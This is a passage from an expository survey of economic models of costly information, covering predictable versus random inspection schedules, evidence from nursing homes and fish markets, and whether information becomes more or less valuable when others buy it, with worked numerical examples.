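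If the regulator wants only to keep the firm working, inspecting at random at a constant rate is optimal, unless the regulator's own discount rate exceeds r + λ, in which case fixed dates are better. Fixed dates are also optimal if the firm needs no incentive and the regulator wants only information. When both purposes matter, the best policy is either fixed dates or a mixture. In the mixture, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a set time after each inspection, then either inspects immediately, with some probability, or begins inspecting at random at a constant rate. The chance of an immediate inspection at the end of the quiet period makes up for the weaker threat during it.

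The fee determines which of these is best. In one version of the model, quality drifts continuously and the regulator dislikes error variance, as the harbour office does. The next table uses the numbers above, with a noise variance of 1 per year and a loss of 1 per year for each unit of error variance. The quiet period in the third row comes from the paper, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

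| Fee per inspection | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | An inspection every 12 weeks |
| 0.1 | An inspection every 28 weeks |
| 0.25 | Nothing for 8 weeks, then about a 1-in-4 chance of an immediate inspection, then 1.34 per year at random |
| 0.4 | 1.34 per year at random from the start, or one every 39 weeks on average |

At the lowest fee, the regulator inspects often enough for its own information that the firm already has sufficient reason to work. Between fees of about 0.07 and 0.20, the regulator would like to inspect less often, but the firm would work less if the fixed gap between inspections exceeded 28 weeks. Above 0.20, the regulator saves money by making some inspections random, and above 0.29 it drops the quiet period entirely. Unlike a tracker, who responds to a higher fee only by waiting longer between observations, this regulator eventually also has to make its inspection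 dates unpredictable.

Random inspections are also best if quality changes very quickly, as in the kitchen that the owner can clean in an hour. Varas and colleagues consider only policies that keep the firm at full effort, but they suspect a regulator could sometimes do better by giving up on a firm after a bad result, much as it might revoke a licence.

### Good news and bad news

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) start with inspections that reveal any past shirking, as a check for grease in the ducts does. This removes the usual advantage of random dates, and whether inspections should be predictable then depends on how shirking affects the length of the job.

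In their model, an agent works on a project that can end in two ways. A breakthrough arrives at rate λG while the agent works, and a breakdown arrives at rate λB while the agent shirks. The agent earns income until the project ends. The inspector commits to a schedule, pays a fee per inspection and ends the project if the agent fails one. Ball and Knoepfle looked for the cheapest schedule that keeps the agent working:

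- If λG is larger than λB, inspections at regular intervals are optimal.
- If λB is larger than λG, inspections at a constant random rate are optimal.
- If the two are equal, both schedules cost the same.

An entrepreneur who diverts the investors' money delays the breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running when a distant inspection date arrives. An honest entrepreneur may well have succeeded by then, in which case the investors never pay for the inspection. Setting a late but certain date therefore helps deter diversion and costs the investors little if the entrepreneur is honest.

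A guard who neglects a nuclear plant is in the opposite position. If the next inspection is far off, the neglect may cause a breakdown first, and the guard will then lose the job anyway. A distant inspection therefore does little to deter neglect, so the guard must always face some chance of an inspection soon.

The next table shows how much the right schedule saves, calculated from Ball and Knoepfle's formulas. The discount rate is 0.1. The entrepreneur earns 1 per year whether working or not, and achieves breakthroughs at a rate of 0.4 per year when working. The guard's net income is 1 per year when shirking and 0.1 when working, and shirking causes breakdowns at a rate of 0.4 per year. Costs are the expected discounted number of fees.

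| Agent | Longest fixed interval | Cost | Lowest random rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | 2.2 years | 0.49 | One per 2.5 years | 0.80 |
| Guard | 1.4 years | 6.7 | One per 2 years | 5.0 |

For the entrepreneur, random inspections cost more than fixed ones, even though the average gap between them is longer. This is because some random inspections come early, while under a fixed schedule 59% of honest entrepreneurs succeed before the first date and never need an inspection.

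Ball and Knoepfle then let some shirking leave no evidence. An agent who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another soon afterwards, so the inspector has a new reason to space inspections out. Regular intervals are now optimal even if λB is somewhat larger than λG. Once λB exceeds a cutoff, the best policy has the same three parts as the mixture that Varas and colleagues found, although this inspector has no use for the information itself. If an agent who returns to work can quickly erase the evidence, random dates are best again, because they prevent the agent from cramming before an inspection.

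Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, finds that when an employer can choose what a check measures as well as when it happens, the best monitoring produces rare but informative signals at random times. To keep an employee working throughout, the signals should be bad news that leads to immediate dismissal, and they should become rarer and more precise over time.

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer who can hold one review and faces a cap on pay. The employer can then reward past effort with good terms for the remaining work. A later review gives better evidence of that effort but leaves less work to offer as a reward. The best fixed date falls partway through the work, though a random date is sometimes better.

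### An inspector who can skip the inspection

So far, the inspector has been able to commit to a schedule. An inspector who can't commit will inspect only when it is worth the cost at the time. Like the follower bakery, an inspector who is sure what an inspection would show has no reason to pay for it, so in a single encounter the threat of inspection can't keep every kitchen clean.

In a long relationship, the inspector may also inspect to show that inspections will continue. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) analyse a firm that moves in and out of compliance with a regulation, partly by luck and partly through its own effort. The firm reports its own breaches and pays fines for them. The inspector inspects only when the firm reports that it is complying, and imposes the largest possible penalty if the report is false.

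If the inspector misses a known date, the firm notices at once and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to keep to the schedule. Random dates make inspections easier to skip, because a month without one doesn't show that the inspector skipped it. Achim and Knoepfle proved that an inspector without commitment can't gain from randomising. In any equilibrium with random dates, the inspector must be indifferent between all the dates on which an inspection might fall, so choosing one of them in advance would leave the inspector no worse off. In the best equilibrium, the inspector inspects after a fixed period of unbroken compliance, and the period restarts after each inspection or breach. The proof covers equilibria in which the firm always makes full effort and reports truthfully.

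If the inspector could commit, random inspections would be strictly cheaper. The lowest inspection rate in Achim and Knoepfle's random scheme is again g/P, where g is the fine a firm avoids per year by hiding a breach and P is the extra loss if the inspector catches it. Suppose shocks arrive once a year on average, and a firm at full effort comes out of 80% of them in compliance. Effort costs 1 per year, the discount rate is 0.1 and the most a firm can lose is 27.5. Their formulas then give g = 1.375 and P = 13.75, so one random inspection per ten years of compliance, on average, is enough. Without commitment, the inspector must inspect after every 1.85 years of unbroken compliance, which works out to about four and a half times as many inspections.

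The difference is so large because a firm in breach can hope for a lucky shock before a known date. The dates must be close together to make that gamble unattractive.

Inspectors therefore have good reason to find ways to commit. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body schedule the inspections and another carry them out and bear the cost, as in German banking supervision. An agency that oversees many firms can also inspect a fixed share of them each year and publish the results. No firm then knows when it will be inspected, but all can see that inspections are still taking place.

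Fixed dates are not always better when the observer can't commit. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes contracts in which random inspection benefits the party who pays for it, even though that party can't commit and must be indifferent about inspecting. It also finds that if the party can commit, there may be no best contract, because the party can always do better by inspecting a little less often and promising a larger payment. The rule m ≥ g/P implies the same if P has no upper limit.

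### Evidence from nursing homes and fish markets

US nursing homes must receive an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, but the timing is easy to guess. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) reports that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Staffing, other measures of care and patient survival are lower while an inspection is unlikely and rise as the next one approaches. Effort increases sharply with the first small rise in the risk of inspection and less with further rises, so spreading the same risk evenly over the year should raise average effort.

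Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and used it to simulate other schedules with the same number of inspections. Lives saved are counted relative to having no inspections. Information is averaged over all weeks, and 100% would mean that the regulator always knew each home's quality exactly.

| Timing | Lives saved per year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
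| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Constant random rate | 978 | 54.8% |

Switching from current timing to a constant random rate would therefore save 92 more lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections would. It would also make extra inspections more useful. Increasing inspections by 25% would save another 247 lives with random dates, compared with 226 under current timing and 202 with fixed dates.

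Random timing doubled the harbour office's error variance, but it would lose the regulator little information. The buoy's position becomes steadily harder to guess, whereas almost half of the variation in nursing homes' quality is permanent. The rest changes so quickly that an inspection reveals little about it six months later, so the regulator would know little about it under any schedule of annual inspections. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would prefer the current timing only if it valued one percentage point of information at more than about 62 lives a year.

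The estimates of lives saved depend on the assumption that homes would respond to a constant risk of inspection as they now respond to the same risk within a cycle. No regulator has tested this by inspecting homes at a constant random rate.

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment on enforcing a ban on hake sales, in which inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one. Vendors hid and froze fish more often when the schedule was predictable. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability, because the extra visits also helped vendors learn the schedule.

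## Does information become more or less valuable when others buy it?

A restaurant's kitchen usually has one inspector, but thousands of investors may pay to learn about the same company. When many players can buy the same information, its value to each depends on how many others have it. Information is a *strategic substitute* if it becomes less valuable to each player as others buy it, and a *strategic complement* if it becomes more valuable.

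Most of the models below are static, meaning players buy information once and then act once. The two dynamic ones are a model of firms that keep resetting their prices and a game in which a very large number of players can buy information at any moment.

### When prices give the information away

In a share market, information is a substitute, meaning that it becomes less valuable when others buy it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) studies a static market for a share that will pay θ + ε. Investors can pay to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. If the share is in a mining company, θ might be the result of a geological survey. The number of shares on offer also varies at random, and investors can't see it.

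Investors who have bought the survey want more shares when the result is good, which pushes up the price. The other investors know this, so they treat a high price as good news. They can't trust it completely, because a shortage of shares also raises the price. As more investors buy the survey, its result explains more of the movement in the price, so the others learn more from the price without paying. Each informed investor also has fewer uninformed ones to profit from.

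In this model, the survey is worth

ln(V₁/V₂) / 2a

where a is the investors' risk aversion, V₁ is the variance of the payout for someone who sees only the price, and V₂ is its variance for someone who has read the survey. The table uses a risk aversion of 1 and a variance of 1 for both θ and ε. (The numbers in this example and the later ones come from the papers' formulas, but most do not appear in the papers.)

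| Share of investors with the survey | Value of the survey, supply variance 1 | Value of the survey, supply variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Investors keep buying the survey until its value has fallen to the fee. At a fee of 0.25, 74% of them buy it if supply is very noisy, and 23% if supply is less noisy. In both markets, the price reveals 35% of the variance in θ. Noise hides information, but it also leads more investors to buy the survey, and Grossman and Stiglitz showed that the two effects cancel exactly as long as some investors buy and others don't.

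A more accurate survey can have fewer buyers. Suppose the payout's total variance stays at 2, the supply variance is 1 and the fee is still 0.25. If the survey explains half of the payout's variance, 74% of investors buy it. If it explains three quarters, 78% do. But the share falls to 53% if it explains 90%, and to 18% if it explains 99%. Investors with a very accurate survey face little risk, so they trade in large amounts, and a few of them are enough to move the price.

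If supply doesn't vary, the market has no equilibrium for any fee below 0.35. Once any share of investors has the survey, the price reveals θ exactly, so each of them would rather save the fee. But if nobody has it, the price reveals nothing and the survey is worth 0.35. Randomising solved a similar problem for the bakeries, but it doesn't help here because even a tiny informed share would make the price reveal θ. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to obtain.

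### When players want to know what others know

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2008), in *Knowing What Others Know*, found that information becomes more valuable when others buy it if players want to act alike (their actions are complements), and less valuable if they want to act differently (their actions are substitutes).

A static investment model from Veldkamp (2009), in *Information Choice in Macroeconomics and Finance*, shows why. Many restaurants in a seaside town decide how much to invest before the season. Each one's best investment is

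(1 − r)s + rK

where s is the strength of demand and K is the average investment in the town. If r is positive, a restaurant should invest more when the others do, perhaps because a lively seafront attracts visitors. If r is negative, it should invest less, because the restaurants mostly take customers from each other. For a fee, a restaurant can learn s exactly.

Learning s is worth half the variance of the restaurant's best investment. K rises and falls with s only if the others know s. With a positive r, this makes the best investment vary more, so learning s is worth more: a restaurant that misjudges demand will also fail to match the others' investment. With a negative r, strong demand is a reason to invest more, but the others' response to it is a reason to invest less. These effects partly cancel, so learning s is worth less.

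| Share of restaurants that know s | Value of knowing s, r = ½ | Value of knowing s, r = −½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Hellwig and Veldkamp point out that a restaurant wanting to differ from the others prefers information the others lack, even though knowing what they know might seem to help it do the opposite.

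Veldkamp uses the same idea to explain why investors hold far more shares from their own country than seems sensible. Shares that others have already learned about are expensive, so investors look for information that others don't have. If an investor starts out knowing slightly more about domestic companies, learning still more about them is the best way to know things foreign investors don't. The investor then buys more of those companies' shares.

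### Why complements can have several equilibria

At a fee of 2, restaurants with r = ½ have two stable equilibria. Nobody buys if nobody else learns s, because learning it is then worth 1, and everybody buys if everybody else learns it, because it is then worth 4. A third equilibrium, in which 59% buy, is unstable because if slightly more restaurants bought, all the rest would want to buy too. With r = −½, there is only one equilibrium share at each fee, because each purchase makes buying less attractive to the other restaurants. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Veldkamp and Kohls, 2012) also proves that a fixed fee for full information can produce several equilibria.

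Complements don't always lead to multiple equilibria. In Hellwig and Veldkamp's static model, the equilibrium is unique if players can adjust the precision of their information smoothly and their errors are independent. Information still becomes more valuable when others buy it, but the diminishing returns to each player's own information outweigh this effect.

Several equilibria reappear if the information is public, so that everyone who buys it sees the same thing, errors included. Suppose the restaurant owners read a local newspaper from the top of the page, at a cost of 2 per story in time. Demand has a variance of 100, and each story reports it with an error of variance 100. With r = ½, and losses equal to the squared distance from the best investment, the stories are worth the following amounts:

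| Story | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the others read it | 50 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Value if the others stop just before it | 12.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A story is worth four times as much to an owner if the others have read it, because it then helps the owner predict what they will do as well as what demand will be. As a result, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reads the same number of stories for any number from three to six. If everyone reads three, nobody wants to read a fourth that the others haven't read, but if everyone reads six, nobody wants to skip the sixth.

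Hellwig and Veldkamp warn that adding a little private noise to public information isn't enough to make the equilibrium unique. People's errors have to be fully independent of one another, which is a strong assumption when everyone reads the same newspaper.

### Firms that keep resetting their prices

Hellwig and Veldkamp then study a dynamic model in which firms set a new price every period but know about demand only up to the last time they paid to update their plans. A firm that pays sees every shock and price since its previous update. The firms want their prices to be close to the average, so their decisions to update are complements.

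If few firms have updated their information recently, the average price hardly responds to demand, so each firm has less reason to find out what demand is and updates less often. Economists built such models to explain why prices respond slowly to changes in demand, and this effect is part of the explanation.

But complementarity also affects when firms update. They want to be informed at the same time as their competitors, so they may all choose the same dates. Prices would then respond to a change in demand late and all at once, when everyone updated, instead of gradually. Since the shocks and past prices are the same for everybody, the rate of updating can also have several equilibrium values, like the number of stories the restaurant owners read. The firms may therefore have to coordinate on one of several intervals between updates, whereas a single observer, such as the harbour office,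 has one best interval.

### A crowd of players and one hidden fact

In *Mean field games with option to buy information*, by D'Auria and Fischer, players choose when to buy information. A *mean field game* has so many players that no single player affects the average, so each responds to the distribution of everyone's positions rather than to particular opponents.

Their linear-quadratic example fits a beach full of ice cream sellers. The sellers start in the middle in the morning. At noon a crowd will gather one unit to the east or one unit to the west, with equal chances. If S is +1 for east and −1 for west, a seller's position X follows

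dX = u dt + dw

where u is the walking speed and w is random motion. Each seller's cost is half the squared speed, added up over the morning, plus a final charge of

(X − S)² + X × G

G is the average of x·exp(−x²) over all the sellers' final positions x. If most sellers end up somewhat to the east, G is positive, and a crowding charge makes ending up in the east more expensive. At any time before noon, a seller can pay a fixed fee to learn S.

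#### Buying as a stopping problem

D'Auria and Fischer proved that choosing when to buy information is a *stopping problem*, both in this example and for general costs. In a stopping problem, someone decides when to end a process and collect the reward available at that moment, such as when to stop waiting for a better offer and sell a house.

Before buying, a seller knows only the odds that the crowd is in the east or the west, so the seller judges every plan by its average cost over the two. A seller who buys pays the fee and then expects the average of the lowest cost achievable if the crowd is in the east and the lowest if it is in the west. The seller keeps walking after the purchase, but for deciding when to buy, the fee plus that average summarises everything that follows. The informed players' problem can therefore be solved first and the result used as the cost of stopping.

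A solution must also be consistent, meaning that the sellers' responses to a distribution of final positions produce that same distribution.

#### Why the sellers buy at once or never

A seller who never learns S aims for the middle and expects to lose 1 at noon because the crowd is one unit away on one side or the other. An informed seller can walk towards the crowd, which reduces that loss to 1/3, including the effort. If the other sellers are uninformed, learning S at the start is therefore worth 2/3. With time τ left, it is worth

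2τ / (1 + 2τ)

which is 0.5 halfway through the morning and 0.17 when a tenth of it remains. The value doesn't depend on where the seller is standing, and nothing that happens during the morning gives a clue about S. Waiting therefore only makes the information less useful, and a seller who is going to pay should do so immediately.

#### The gap between the two prices

With a morning of length 1, noise variance 1 and the final charges above, nobody buying is an equilibrium if the fee is above 0.667. If everybody buys, the sellers end up an average of 0.59 units towards the crowd, and G is 0.223 on that side. Following the crowd then means paying the crowding charge, so knowing S is worth only

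(2/3) × (1 − 0.223/2)² = 0.526

It is an equilibrium for every seller to buy the information only below this fee. The information is worth about a fifth less to a seller when the others also buy it, so the sellers' purchases are substitutes.

At a fee of 0.6, neither outcome is an equilibrium. If nobody else buys, each seller should buy, and if everybody else does, each seller should save the fee. D'Auria and Fischer give conditions only for the two extreme cases. In their model, a purchase can depend only on the player's starting point and the random motion so far, so sellers who all start at the same place can't divide themselves into buyers and non-buyers at the outset. If they could toss a coin, the following shares would make everyone indifferent:

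| Fee | Share of sellers who buy at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 81% |
| 0.60 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 11% |
| 0.70 | 0% |

Grossman and Stiglitz found the same kind of balance between informed and uninformed investors. If the sellers had different starting points, those could replace the coin.

If the crowding charge is reversed, so that sellers benefit from being near each other, information becomes a complement, worth more when others buy it. Everyone buying is then an equilibrium at fees up to 0.843, and nobody buying is still an equilibrium at fees above 0.667, so both are equilibria between those fees. When information was a substitute, neither was an equilibrium at fees between the two thresholds.

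The example leaves out the effect that mattered most in the share market, because uninformed sellers can't see where the others are walking. On a real beach, they could follow the informed sellers without paying, and the information would lose much more than a fifth of its value. The same restriction applies in the version with a finite number of players. For that version, D'Auria and Fischer prove that the mean field strategies are close to an equilibrium when there are many players. The remaining incentive to deviate shrinks to zero as the number of players grows, but they don't say how quickly.

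#### When the time of purchase depends on position

In D'Auria and Fischer's second example, players do wait. Each player starts at one of two points on either side of the middle, and the correct direction is again hidden. At the end, each player is rewarded for how far they have gone in the correct direction, but the reward is smaller if the other players end up far from the middle. Informed players move in the correct direction at a constant speed.

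The fee now depends on time and position. In the illustrated version, players start 1.35 units from the middle and buy as soon as they are within √(1 − t) of it, where t is the share of the time that has passed. This buying zone extends 1 unit either side of the middle at the start and half a unit when a quarter of the time is left. Until players enter the zone, they move randomly while steering slightly towards the middle, and some never reach it before time runs out.

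They wait because the information is a better bargain near the middle. Its value is the same everywhere, but the fee is 0.019 below that value in the middle and only 0.009 below it at the edge of the zone at the start. D'Auria and Fischer chose the fee to produce this boundary. The example therefore proves that the time of purchase can depend on position, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen with an ordinary fee. With a flat fee, these players too would buy at once or never.

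The size of the buying zone has little effect on how fast informed players move. The strength of the interaction matters much more, and informed players move more slowly the more the other players' positions reduce the reward.

### Paying for precision

The sellers either learn the hidden fact exactly or learn nothing. Many economists instead let players choose how accurate their information is, at a cost that rises with accuracy. They usually measure accuracy using information theory.

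*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a fact with two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0.693 at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which a report reduces entropy, and the player pays a price k for each unit of it. In an example from Jeong's *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, a firm thinks that a market is equally likely to be good or bad. A report that is right 60% of the time provides 0.020 units of information, and one that is right 80% of the time provides 0.193, almost ten times as much. A report that is always right provides 0.693.

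A firm that only has to decide whether to enter needs only two possible reports, "enter" and "stay out", since any further detail would cost money without changing the decision. Jeong uses a known result about the best reports to buy. If entering would pay U, the firm enters with probability

p·exp(U/k) / (p·exp(U/k) + 1 − p)

where p is its overall chance of entering. A firm that stands to gain or lose 1 at even odds therefore buys a report that is right 88% of the time when k is 0.5, and 73% when k is 1. With a fixed fee, a firm stops buying once the fee passes a threshold, but here it just settles for a less accurate report.

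#### Two cafés with accuracy for sale

Two cafés decide whether to open for the winter. Opening pays 1 in a good season and −1 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If the cafés are complements, a café that opens gains 0.5 if the other also opens and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. If they are substitutes, it loses 0.5 if the other also opens and gains 0.5 if it doesn't. Each café buys its own report for 0.5 per unit, and the reports' errors are independent.

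| Effect of the other café | Accuracy each café buys | Amount each spends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.16 |
| Complement | 95% | 0.24 |
| Substitute | 80% | 0.10 |

As with the restaurants, a neighbour with accurate information opens when the season is good, so judging the season correctly matters more to a complementary café and less to a competing one.

At a price of 1, the complementary cafés have at least three equilibria. In one, each buys a report that is right 78% of the time. In another, neither buys any information and both always open, and in a third, neither buys any and both always stay closed. The cafés do best when they always open, which earns each of them an average of 0.5, compared with 0.19 after costs when they buy reports. Being reliable neighbours is worth more to them than knowing the season. (Competing cafés can also do without information at this price, if one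 always opens and the other never does.)

#### Choosing what to learn, and from whom

Denti (2016) distinguishes between rigid and flexible choices of information. In most models of coordination, including Hellwig and Veldkamp's, the choice is rigid, meaning players can change only how noisy a given kind of signal is. Yang (2015) made it flexible, so players can also choose what their signals are about. Yang's model is static, and Jeong describes it as an investment game in which two players, each with two actions, want to coordinate.

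Flexibility in what to learn matters if there are middling seasons in which a café should open only if its neighbour does. A café can then pay to learn only whether the season is good enough for its neighbour to open. It checks whether the season is very good if the neighbour opens only in very good seasons, and whether it is at least fair if the neighbour opens in fair ones too. When information is cheap, both patterns can be equilibria, because each café can buy a report that tests for the threshold the other uses.

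Yang still assumed that players' errors were independent given the true state. According to Jeong, Denti's 2023 paper, *Unrestricted information acquisition*, extended the framework so that players can learn about each other's information as well as the state. The café example shows why players might want to do this. When each café relies on its own report, which is 78% accurate, the two make different decisions about a third of the time. If they read the same report, they would always make the same decision, and each café's average payoff before costs would rise from 0.36 to 0.53, even though neither would know more about the season.

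### Evidence from airlines and the laboratory

Jeong cites several experiments, including Almog and Martin's 2024 test of rational inattention in games, as evidence that people tend to acquire costly information when they are unsure of their payoffs. Whether they buy more or less when others buy is a separate question. Morgan and Várdy's leader-follower experiment couldn't test this because only one of the two players could buy information. A direct test would vary the number of informed opponents and measure how much each participant is willing to pay for information.

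Jeong used data on 7,882 US airline routes from the second quarter of 2010. The model is static and, on each route, treats the low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the other. At least one low-cost carrier served 23% of the routes, and at least one other airline served 77%. Each player decides whether to serve a route without knowing exactly how profitable it will be, and can buy information about its own profit at a price proportional to mutual information. The route's population and each player's presence at the two airports also affect profit.

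Jeong estimates that low-cost carriers bought an average of 0.036 units of information per route and the other airlines 0.054. On a question with two equally likely answers, these amounts would be enough to answer correctly 63% and 66% of the time, respectively. Jeong suggests that low-cost carriers buy less because their business model puts more emphasis on keeping costs down.

The estimates can't establish this, because the data contain no spending on information. Jeong sets the price per unit of information to 1 for both groups and assumes that their profits are equally uncertain, so in the model the difference can come only from how attractive the routes look beforehand. A group buys little information about a route that is clearly good or clearly bad, and airport presence seems to separate good routes from bad ones more clearly for low-cost carriers than for the others.

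Jeong also compares this model with one in which each group knows its own profit for free. The model with costly information fits the data better, with a log likelihood of −5,839 compared with −5,987, but the comparison slightly favors it. Its formula includes p, the group's overall chance of entering, which Jeong first estimates for each type of route from the same entry decisions that the model is then used to explain. The model with free information doesn't use this estimate.

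The airline study also can't show whether information purchases are substitutes or complements. Jeong assumes that the two groups' unknown profits are independent, so one group's information would not help the other estimate its own profits. A rival's information matters only if it changes how often the rival enters. Entry by low-cost airlines reduces the other airlines' estimated profits, but the effect of the other airlines' entry on low-cost airlines' profits is too small to distinguish from zero. To find out whether one firm's purchase makes others less likely to buy, researchers would need a case where firms pay to learn the same fact, such as the demand for a new route, and a record of which firms paid.
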